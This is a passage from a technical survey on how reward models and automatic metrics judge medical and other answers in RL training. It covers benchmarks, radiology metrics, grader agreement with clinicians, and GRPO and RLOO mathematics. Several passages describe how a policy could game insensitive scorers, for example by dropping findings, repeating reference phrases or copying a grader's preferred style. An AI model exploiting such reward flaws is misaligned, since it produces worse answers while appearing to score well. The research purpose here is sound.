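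Skywork had the highest overall average, at 70.1%. The middle column is the best measure of insensitivity to meaning, since style cannot help or hurt a model there. A model that recognized the correct response in half of the pairs and guessed in the rest would get 75% in that column, about the same as Skywork. Scores in the right-hand column also reflect a bias towards longer, formatted text. SOLAR seems to have the opposite bias, as it does better when the correct response is plainer.

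Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety prompts, where one response refuses and the other complies, but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Reward models seem to detect differences in what a response does much better than errors inside it, such as mistaking "left" for "right" in an X-ray report.

These models are two years old, and newer ones probably do better. *RM-R1* (2025) and *AdaJudge* (2026) still use *RM-Bench* to test new reward models.

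### Edits that should change nothing

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models still prefer the better response after edits that should not change which response is better. They applied 28 kinds of edits to the pairs in *RewardBench*, including paraphrases, typing errors, added quotation marks and changes of format. Most of these edits keep the meaning. The ten reward models they tested often became less accurate, in many cases less accurate than random guessing.

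In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, so the model had been relying partly on the format to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. Some edits hardly affected the ranking but still changed the scores drastically, so Wu and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy as a lower bound on the problem.

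They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating of a response $y$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of it, the loss is

$$\big(r(y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(y)-r(\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second, weighted by $\alpha = 10$, penalizes any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this method and standard training.

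| Prompts | Standard, original pairs | Standard, edited pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The new loss improved accuracy on edited pairs in three of the four categories but lowered it on the original pairs in all four. Some of the lost accuracy may have been illusory, as with the boxes. But the new loss could also make a reward model less sensitive to real differences, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some. If a paraphrase dropped a "not", the loss's second term taught the reward model to ignore the negation. That would look like an improvement in a test with only harmless edits.

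### Altered and missing questions

A reward model takes both the question and the answer as input, so researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change the question. The score should fall if the answer no longer fits the question.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate the probability that a worked solution to a mathematics problem is correct, rather than predicting which response people prefer. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions and measured how much the scores changed when they removed the question, paired the solution with another question or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

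Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question had a moderate effect. Changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Removing the question also made little difference when a reward model chose among solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on four mathematics benchmarks without selection. When it wrote 16 solutions per problem and a reward model picked one, the average rose to 66.5%. When the reward model picked without seeing the question, the average was 66.1%, so about four fifths of the gain remained.

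Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that they understand the problem less than people assume. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and often its goal, so a reader could judge most of it without seeing the question. Changing the numbers has a large effect, which shows that the reward models do compare the solution with the question when the question is provided.

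The same experiment could give very different results on short clinical answers. An answer such as "Left pneumothorax" includes nothing from the question, so a scorer that relied on coherence would have almost nothing to assess.

Similarity rewards do not use the question, so changing the question does not change the score. This is harmless as long as the reference contains everything the question requires. But if the question is about the left lung and the reference just says "pneumothorax", the score cannot penalize an answer about the right lung for naming the wrong side.

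### What a high ranking score leaves out

Current reward models do well on the standard benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the top models agree with the annotated preferences 94% of the time on *RewardBench* and 84% of the time on its successor, *RewardBench 2*. The second figure may not reflect the newest models, since it matches the 84.1% that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues reported in *RewardBench 2* (2025).

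The two percentages reflect more similar performance than they appear to, because most of *RewardBench 2* requires the reward model to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. Random guessing therefore gives 25% instead of 50%. A model that ranked each pair correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three comparisons right 83% of the time.

The part of *RewardBench 2* most relevant to insensitivity contains 475 prompts about facts. Some of the wrong responses came from language models that Malik and colleagues had instructed to make subtle factual errors. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the accurate response 84.6% of the time. But a response could enter the benchmark only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. A response was left out if only one of them detected its error, and could be included as correct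 if neither did. This filter therefore removes many of the subtly wrong responses that would be hardest for a grader to judge.

Accuracy also does not measure the size of the gap between two scores. A scorer that gives a correct answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.501 and 0.499. In a composite reward, however, even a small bonus for copied wording could reverse the second scorer's ranking.

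The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* takes gaps between scores into account. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model's result depends partly on whether it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the range of scores among the correct ones.

The Wimbledon example from the first section shows what the second requirement adds. Robert Farah was the only champion whom Skywork V1 scored below an incorrect answer. Without him, every correct answer would outscore every incorrect one, and the model would get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. But the smallest margin between a correct and an incorrect answer would be only 3.4, while the scores of correct answers would differ by up to 14.1. A policy trained on these scores could gain much more by switching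 from one correct answer to another than by correcting a wrong one.

The Ties subset supplies a sixth of the overall *RewardBench 2* score, and Viswanathan and colleagues use it to test a method that groups similar rewards together. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the subset out because it does not fit a set-up in which graders choose the best of four responses. Its *RewardBench 2* result therefore does not measure the gaps between rewards.

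### From test pairs to training

An invented edit may not resemble the errors a policy makes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic errors do not cover real ones well. For example, a policy answering a question about an X-ray may seldom write the exact negation of the truth, and may more often add an unsupported finding, hedge, or give a plausible diagnosis that the image does not show.

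The mathematics and code pairs in *RM-Bench* are more realistic in this respect, since GPT-4o made those errors unprompted. Skywork was less accurate on them than on the inserted factual errors in chat (69.5%). This could mean that natural errors are harder to detect, or equally that mathematics and code are harder to judge.

A fixed test also leaves out the effect of training. The policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well, so a type of error that is rare at first can become common if the scorer misses it. A scorer that fails on 2% of test pairs might fail much more often on answers the policy writes after a thousand updates.

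Benchmark scores have had mixed success in predicting training results. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between scores on *RM-Bench* and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for *RewardBench*. They call the relationship strong, but it is based on four reward models and does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that, among top reward models, higher scores on *RewardBench* go with worse results after training.

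Malik and colleagues provide the largest comparison. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 finished answers, their scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores predicted the results of training less well. Of 17 reward models used to train policies with PPO, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all on the final tests, mostly because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

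## Comparisons of automatic scores with clinicians' ratings

Researchers can test an automatic score on naturally occurring errors, rather than on edited answers, by measuring how well it agrees with clinicians' ratings of the same texts. Most of this work uses chest X-ray reports.

### Error counts for X-ray reports

The *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* covers 50 chest X-ray studies. Each study has the original radiologist's report as the reference and four candidate reports. Six board-certified radiologists compared all 200 candidates with their references. They counted errors in six categories, including false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, and marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

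The candidates in *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) are real reports on other patients, not model outputs. Each was chosen because it scored highly against the reference on one of four automatic metrics. This makes the test harder, and closer to the cases a metric has to score during training.

Researchers built new metrics around these error counts. RadCliQ is a linear model fitted to the radiologists' counts. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, it combines BLEU, BERTScore, the similarity of embeddings from the radiology model CheXbert, and RadGraph F1, which measures the overlap in findings, body parts and the relations between them. *GREEN* (2024) uses a language model to list a report's errors in six categories, separating significant errors from insignificant ones. Its developers trained a smaller model on GPT-4's analyses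 of altered reports.

Studies usually use Kendall's tau to measure agreement between a metric and radiologists. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *FineRadScore* (2024) reports a tau of 0.615 for RadCliQ on 40 held-out reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.450 to 0.749. Over the whole dataset, *RaTEScore* (2024) reports 0.527 for its own metric and *ReFINE* (2024) reports 0.751.

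Schwartz and colleagues found that the length of a report alone has a tau of 0.546 with its error count, so ranking reports from shortest to longest would have matched the radiologists slightly better than RaTEScore did. *RaTEScore* also criticizes the error counts for ignoring length, since they treat a one-sentence report and a twenty-sentence report with the same number of errors as equally bad.

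### Why a dataset correlation can mislead

GRPO compares only rollouts for the same question, and these usually differ much less in quality than the texts in a dataset. A dataset may include easy and hard cases and outputs from good and bad systems, whereas eight rollouts from one policy may all give the same diagnosis and differ in one detail.

Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and the noise is equally large everywhere. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality over the dataset, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of quality within a group of rollouts, divided by its standard deviation over the dataset. The correlation within the group is then

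$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.80$ and $u = 0.2$, the numerator is 0.16 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.0256} \approx 0.62$, so the correlation falls to about 0.26. It falls because the answers vary less in quality while the scorer remains as noisy as before, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of pairs in the right order is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$, where $r$ is the correlation. This share falls from 80% across the dataset to 58% within the group, compared with 50% for guessing.

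The one-fifth ratio is only an illustration, and the assumption of constant noise may be too pessimistic. Some noise affects every rollout for a question equally, as when unusual wording in the reference lowers all the scores. GRPO removes this shared noise when it subtracts the group mean. A correlation can therefore fall by less than the formula predicts, or rise, when researchers compare only texts about the same case.

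### Reports on the same X-ray

Schwartz and colleagues made this comparison on ReXVal. They counted a pair of reports on the same X-ray as correctly ranked if the report with fewer errors scored higher. The table gives the percentage of correctly ranked pairs, excluding pairs that the metric scored equally. The first column combines false and missed findings.

| Metric | Both kinds of error | False findings | Missed findings |
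|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9 | 77.7 | 68.7 |
| GREEN | 73.9 | 71.4 | 68.5 |
| RadFact | 72.6 | 76.9 | 55.8 |
| RadGraph F1 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 49.7 |
| BERTScore | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.2 | 46.1 | 51.9 |
| BLEU-4 | 45.1 | 42.2 | 49.1 |

The top three metrics all use a language model to count errors or check statements. BERTScore was barely better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on either false findings or missed findings alone. Yet *Faithful AI in Medicine* reports that BERTScore was among the more reliable metrics in the study that introduced RadCliQ. A metric can evidently look useful across a dataset and still do little to distinguish between reports on the same patient.

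If ties count as half correct, CRIMSON's result falls to about 72.6%, which implies that it tied roughly one pair in six.

RadRef, the metric that Schwartz and colleagues propose, tied 38% of pairs and ranked 73.1% of the others correctly. It needs no reference report. Instead, a model that can read images estimates the probability $I$ that each of 69 findings is present on the X-ray. Before weighting, a report scores $I - 0.75$ for stating that a finding is present, $0.25 - I$ for denying it, and 0 for leaving it out. In one real case the estimate for pneumothorax was 0.02, so "no pneumothorax" would score 0.23 and "pneumothorax" would score $-0.73$.

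RadRef clearly separates a finding from its negation, but it does not score the side or severity of a finding, so "left pneumothorax" and "right pneumothorax" get the same score. This did not hurt its result on ReXVal, which was within a point of GREEN's, because Schwartz and colleagues used only the radiologists' counts of false and missed findings.

Schwartz and colleagues also compared reports by MAIRA-2, a model that writes X-ray reports, with an empty report. Over 150 studies, with ties counted as half, the empty report won 90.7% of the time on BERTScore, 54.7% on CRIMSON and 10.7% on GREEN. The empty report may sometimes deserve the higher score, since a report full of errors can be worse than none. Even so, a policy trained on BERTScore could probably raise its reward by leaving findings out. CRIMSON has a milder version of this problem, although it ranks real reports better than any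 other metric in the table.

### Significant and insignificant errors

*ReEvalMed* (2025) notes that clinicians generally tolerate differences in style and in details that don't affect care. It also criticizes ReXVal for recording how many errors were significant but not why, which makes it hard to build the radiologists' reasoning into a metric.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, collected new error counts for 208 studies, each with three reports written by models. Over all 624 reports, GREEN had a tau of only 0.183 with the number of significant errors, and RadCliQ had 0.107. Signs are reversed so that a positive value means higher scores for reports with fewer errors. BERTScore, at 0.027, was indistinguishable from zero. Reports with higher scores on CheXbert F1, which compares 14 disease labels, tended to have a slightly larger number of significant errors.

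When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same study, GREEN's correlation barely changed, at 0.195, while BERTScore's rose to 0.160. Range restriction would have lowered BERTScore's correlation, so the rise suggests that differences between studies had been hiding a weak but real relationship. No metric correlated significantly with the number of insignificant errors. This would be desirable in a reward that tracked significant errors well, but most of the metrics did not.

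The next table shows the best metric for each type of significant error, again for reports on the same study. SRR-BERT compares 55 disease labels, and RadEvalBERTScore uses embeddings from a model trained on radiology reports.

| Type of significant error | Best metric | Tau | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | SRR-BERT | 0.51 | yes |
| Poor grammar or readability | RadCliQ | 0.35 | yes |
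| Invented comparison with an earlier scan | BERTScore | 0.15 | no |
| Missed change since an earlier scan | BLEU | 0.13 | no |
| False finding | GREEN | 0.08 | no |
| Wrong location | BERTScore | 0.07 | no |
| Wrong severity | RadEvalBERTScore | 0.03 | no |

The metrics detected bad grammar better than they detected findings reported in the wrong place. This is the best evidence from real reports that errors such as "left" for "right" hardly affect these scores. It is not conclusive, because each of these error types occurred in only some of the studies and the intervals are wide. For wrong locations, BERTScore's interval includes a tau of about 0.2.

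Xu and colleagues conclude that GREEN is the most reliable single metric for significant errors. Two of them helped develop GREEN, but it also performed strongly in the independent comparison by Schwartz and colleagues, which makes the conclusion more credible.

### Disagreement between radiologists

Correlations can also be low because clinicians disagree with each other. Schwartz and colleagues had two board-certified radiologists check 200 reports on 100 X-rays, half written by models and half by other radiologists. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in one reader's counts reflects real differences between reports, was only 0.21, and it was 0.35 for the average of the two readers.

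Agreement this low limits how well any metric can correlate with the readers' ratings. If the readers' mistakes are independent of the metric's, even a metric that tracked the true number of errors perfectly would have an expected correlation of $\sqrt{0.21} \approx 0.46$ with one reader and $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ with the average. A tau of 0.2 is therefore not as bad as it looks, although these readers may have agreed less than the radiologists in *RadEval* did.

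When the readers ranked reports on the same X-ray by missed findings, the tau between their rankings was 0.386. RadRef's tau with their average was 0.295, not far below the agreement between radiologists.

The two radiologists' ratings also weaken the case for GREEN. When Schwartz and colleagues ranked the 100 model-written reports by false findings, across different X-rays, GREEN agreed with the two readers on 51.6% and 58.7% of pairs, neither significantly better than chance. BERTScore agreed somewhat more often (59.0% and 67.7%), and CRIMSON again agreed most often (75.8% and 76.0%). GREEN's large advantage over BERTScore on ReXVal may therefore not carry over to text a policy writes during training.

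### Free-text medical answers

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for answers to patients' questions. Two dermatologists rated 300 answers to 100 questions about skin problems, and two doctors, specialists in general surgery and emergency medicine, rated 279 answers to 93 questions about wounds. Language models wrote the answers in both sets, and doctors wrote the reference answers. A third English set contains 233 answers to 40 consumer health questions, each answer already rated by one expert.

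The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients (Kendall, Pearson and Spearman) between the automatic scores and the overall rating. The percentages in brackets show how often the scorer agreed with the experts on whether one answer was better than, worse than or equal to another.

| Scorer | Skin | Wounds | Consumer health |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.33 (57%) | 0.22 (45%) | 0.41 (29%) |
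| GPT-4o | 0.38 (58%) | 0.38 (59%) | 0.39 (65%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 (62%) | 0.37 (64%) | 0.43 (64%) |

By correlation, the graders clearly beat BERTScore only on wounds. On consumer health, BERTScore's correlation was about as high as theirs, but it was right on fewer than half as many pairs. The rule for ties may explain much of this gap. Yim and colleagues counted two BERTScores as equal if they differed by less than 0.05. That tolerance could be too wide, so that correctly ordered answers counted as ties, or too narrow, so that equally good answers counted as different. GRPO has no such tolerance, so BERTScore's low accuracy on pairs alone doesn't show that it would give a poor training signal.

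A smaller experiment on the wound questions gives more direct evidence of insensitivity. Yim and colleagues scored one doctor's answer against the other doctors' answers, as if a model had written it. Its average BERTScore was 0.6634, compared with 0.6640 for GPT-4o's answers. But human experts gave the doctors' answers 0.975 and GPT-4o's answers 0.863.

The GPT-4o grader did worse on this comparison, scoring the wrong group higher by a wide margin. It gave the doctors' answers 0.552 and GPT-4o's answers 0.615. In Chinese, it gave them 0.660 and 0.783, while the experts gave them 0.975 and 0.661. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two. The grader may also give higher scores to answers in GPT-4o's own style. In either case, a policy trained with this grader could earn a higher reward by writing like GPT-4o than by writing like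 a doctor.

On the wound questions, BERTScore correlated more strongly with ratings of writing style (0.25) than with ratings of factual accuracy (0.15), averaged over the references. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.22 for style and 0.35 for accuracy. On the skin questions, though, BERTScore correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.32) than with style (0.19).

BERTScore did best on two of the Chinese sets. Its correlation with factual consistency was 0.39 on skin questions, compared with 0.38 for Gemini, and 0.36 on patient–doctor conversations, compared with 0.30 for Gemini. Yim and colleagues suggest that the shorter answers helped, which fits the earlier calculation that one wrong word changes the average less in a long answer. The Chinese ratings came from a single rater with medical school training but no residency.

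The graders depended heavily on reference answers. On wound questions, GPT-4o's average correlation with clinicians' ratings was 0.24 without a reference, 0.32 with one and 0.38 with three. On skin questions, it was 0.18 without a reference and 0.42 with one, and adding more didn't help. Training sets often store only one reference per question, so the results with three references may overstate how well a grader would work as a reward.

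### Physicians' criteria and newer graders

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria that physicians helped write. A grader decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared some of these decisions with physicians' and measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

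*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, 0.693 for Kimi K2 and 0.670 for Qwen3-32B. After training on HealthBench questions, Qwen3-32B surpassed the physicians' own average agreement on two themes, global health and responding under uncertainty, so some of the remaining disagreement is between physicians.

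An agreement of 0.709 may still be too low to separate similar rollouts. If half of the criteria are met and both kinds of mistake are equally common, it means that about 71% of the grader's decisions are correct. With 11 equally weighted criteria, about the average in Ye and colleagues' training data, an answer that meets six would then outscore one that meets five only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half and assuming the grader's mistakes are independent. The true figure could be higher, because a grader that misreads a criterion may make the same mistake on both answers, which cancels out.

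Graders that differ only slightly in their agreement with clinicians can still give very different scores. Ye and colleagues had three graders score Qwen3-32B's answers to the hardest 1,000 questions. The average score was 0.147 with GPT-4.1, 0.250 with Kimi K2 and 0.288 with Qwen3-32B itself. GRPO would cancel a grader's leniency if the leniency raised every rollout's score equally. But a lenient grader may credit both an answer that meets a criterion and one that misses it, and then the reward no longer reflects that difference.

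Most of the evidence that graders beat similarity metrics comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The most recent result is for CRIMSON, a 2026 metric that uses a language model to compare reports. On ReXVal, it was 19 percentage points more accurate than BERTScore at ranking pairs of reports on the same X-ray. Graders built on the strongest models of 2026 probably do better still, since larger models generally agreed more closely with the physicians on HealthBench. But agreement rose by only 0.039 from Qwen3-32B to GPT-4.1, and part of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among physicians, which a stronger grader cannot remove.

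## What the mathematics says about learning from nearly equal scores

A scorer can give nearly equal scores to different answers and still rank them correctly. The way the training code turns scores into updates largely determines whether the policy then learns slowly, at normal speed or in the wrong direction. It matters particularly whether the code divides by the spread of the scores, as GRPO does.

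### Training without division

Some methods subtract an average reward but don't divide by anything. RLOO, for example, takes each rollout's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of training is slow when the scores are close together, however accurate the reward model is.

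They work with reward variance, the variance of the scores over all the answers that the current policy might give to a question. It is the square of the spread in a very large group. For each question $x$, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first theorem gives a minimum for the time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

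$$t \;\ge\; \text{constant}\times(\text{average reward variance at the start})^{-1/3}$$

The constant depends on that amount, the penalty, the length of the answers and the network. The minimum time holds for any reward function, so it applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the training score. If all the gaps between scores shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long. The actual slowdown can be greater. Without the penalty, for example, training would take ten times as long, because every update would be a tenth of its former size.

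The proof starts from the gradient. A simplified policy might store one adjustable number for each possible answer and convert these numbers into probabilities. Raising the number for answer $y$ then changes the expected reward at the rate $p_y(r_y-\bar r)$, where $p_y$ is the answer's probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If the policy gives the four chest X-ray answers from the first section equal probability, the gradient has a length of 0.015 with the similarity scores and 0.217 with a correct True/False grader, about 15 times as long.

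Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, both the gradient and the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The policy's parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time. The probabilities of its answers barely change during that time, so true quality can't rise quickly.

The penalty also limits how strongly the policy can favor an answer that scores only slightly higher, and longer training can't remove this limit. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a gap of 0.5 between two scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000, but a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.22.

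An accurate reward model can still have these problems, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, so training with it can be arbitrarily slow. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest, so training with it raises true quality quickly if the policy already produces that answer sometimes. The theorem proves only that such reward models exist for the simplified policy, not that inaccurate reward models are usually better.

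Razin and colleagues tested the theory with RLOO on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of answers that came from the policy itself, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

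The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of 0.111. The other five had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. The table gives correlations with the rise in reward after one pass through the training questions.

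| Property of the reward model | Rise in the reward used for training | Rise in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from the preference dataset | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Six reward models are a small sample. Among the first five, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers, so the evidence for variance rather than accuracy as the explanation comes mostly from the sixth. Another run also supports the variance explanation. ArmoRM's own scores, which were perfectly accurate by definition but had a variance of only 0.256, were at first a worse training reward than one of the imperfect models. But with longer training on an imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

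### One reward model, two policies

Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. Suppose the correct answer is "left pneumothorax", and a scorer gives 0.9 to a pneumothorax on either side and 0.1 to "no pneumothorax". A policy that gives the correct answer half of the time and otherwise misses the pneumothorax has a reward variance of 0.16. A policy that always finds the pneumothorax but names the wrong side half of the time has a reward variance of zero. Both policies are right half of the time, but only the first can learn from this scorer. Training could also turn the first kind of policy into the second, once its only remaining errors are about the side.

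The third theorem generalizes this point. It describes two reward models and two families of starting policies, all equally good by the true reward. Each reward model trains one family quickly but can take arbitrarily long to train the other.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. High variance, like high accuracy, does not guarantee a large rise in the true reward.

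### What GRPO's division restores

GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, which cancels their scale. The scores 0.981, 0.983, 0.985 and 0.987 have a mean of 0.984 and a standard deviation of about 0.0022, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1 get the same advantages.

With GRPO and a single reward, a weak gradient is therefore not the problem. Dividing by the spread of the scores also stops the penalty for drifting from the reference model from gaining relative weight as the scores get closer. Razin's theorem still applies when the scores tie exactly, or when the small constant that many programs add to the denominator is larger than the spread.

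Razin and colleagues write that the implications of their theory carry over to GRPO, and they repeated the comparison of public reward models using GRPO. But the best reward model can differ between policies even if the scale of the rewards has no effect, because a reward model may rank one policy's answers more accurately than another's.

### Enlarged scoring errors

The division enlarges scoring errors along with real differences. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language models that act over many steps, derive a lower bound on the resulting noise. They assume that the reward for an answer is a fixed value plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\hat g$ is the update estimated from $K$ rollouts and $g$ is its expected value, then

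$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{RV}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2$$

where RV is the reward variance and $s$ is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. The ratio $\sigma^2/\mathrm{RV}$ is the share of the reward variance that comes from random error. It can't exceed 1, because RV includes the error.

Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true scores on a question have a spread of 0.3, error makes up 0.1% of the variance. If they have a spread of 0.003, error makes up 92%, so the minimum noise is about 800 times as high. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$, or 0.0001, for both questions.

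The division multiplies signal and noise by the same number, so it doesn't make the information from any single question worse. It does change the balance between questions, because a question on which the scores are almost entirely error gets advantages as large as one on which the scorer clearly separates good answers from bad.

Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, $\sqrt{K}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}}/\sigma$. Because RV includes the error, this bound never falls below $\sqrt{K}$, or about 2.8 for eight rollouts. Their assumptions allow a tighter bound. Random error averages out of the expected update, so only the spread $\tau$ of the true scores contributes to the signal, and the ratio is at most $\sqrt{K}\cdot\tau/\sigma$. In the example with eight rollouts, the tighter bound is 85 for the first question and 0.85 for the second.

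Random errors do harm even though they have no consistent direction. If every update were pure noise with an average squared length of $v$, the expected squared distance from the starting parameters after $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ would be $\eta^2 T v$. The policy would drift further from its starting point the longer it trained.

Similarity rewards have a different and probably worse problem. BERTScore and cosine similarity always give the same answer the same score, so $\sigma$ and the bound on the noise are both zero, but their errors are systematic. If an answer scores 0.004 higher because it repeats a phrase from the reference, it gets that extra score at every step. The division enlarges the difference, and the policy can learn to repeat such phrases.

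A grader whose scores vary from run to run is closer to what Wang and colleagues assume, and averaging its scores helps, but it can take many runs. If two answers have average grades 0.003 apart and each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes about 90 grades per answer to make the gap twice its standard error.

### The share of each part in a composite reward

In a composite reward, as in the first section's example, the other parts can outweigh one with a narrow spread. Liu and colleagues derive the Normalized Contribution Index (NCI) to measure this effect. Let the total reward be $r=\sum_k\gamma_k R_k$, where $R_k$ is one part of the reward and $\gamma_k$ is its weight. The advantage of rollout $i$ is then

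$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma(r)}=\sum_k\frac{\gamma_k\,(R_{k,i}-\bar R_k)}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $\sigma$ now denotes the spread within the group. Multiplying and dividing each term by that part's own spread gives

$$A_i=\sum_k\alpha_k Z_{k,i},\qquad \alpha_k=\gamma_k\frac{\sigma(R_k)}{\sigma(r)},\qquad Z_{k,i}=\frac{R_{k,i}-\bar R_k}{\sigma(R_k)}$$

Each $Z_k$ has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, so $\alpha_k$ is the part's actual weight in the advantage. It shrinks as the part's spread shrinks, whatever weight the developers chose.

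The advantages have a variance of 1 by construction. Expanding that variance gives

$$1=\mathrm{Cov}(A,A)=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_k,A)=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\rho(R_k,r)$$

The last step holds because the covariance of two quantities with a spread of 1 is their correlation $\rho$, and standardizing a quantity doesn't change its correlations. Each term of the sum is the NCI of one part:

$$\mathrm{NCI}_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{\sigma(R_k)}{\sigma(r)}\,\rho(R_k,r)$$

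Suppose word overlap and semantic similarity have equal weights, are uncorrelated, and have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.03. For uncorrelated parts, the NCI is the part's weighted variance divided by the total variance. The NCI of semantic similarity is therefore $0.0009/(0.09+0.0009)$, or about 1%, and that of word overlap is about 99%. If both parts are normally distributed, the total reward ranks two rollouts in the same order as their semantic scores only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

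The semantic part would need ten times the weight of word overlap to contribute equally. Standardizing each part before summing, as the GDPO method does, has the same effect without manual tuning. Either change also enlarges the semantic part's errors.

A high NCI doesn't show that a part is right, and "share" is only an approximate description of it. In the four-answer example from the first section, the semantic part has an NCI of 2.9%. More than half of that comes from its correlation with word overlap, since both scores are higher for the negated and wrong-side answers. If the similarity scores are replaced with better ones, 0.97 for the paraphrase and 0.93 for each of the three wrong answers, the NCI of the semantic part falls to −7% and that of word overlap rises to 107%. The better scores get a negative NCI because they are negatively correlated with word overlap, which dominates the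 total. Liu and colleagues use the index to follow the parts during training, where a falling value could mean either that a part's scores are less spread out or that they conflict more with the other parts.

### When the other parts tie

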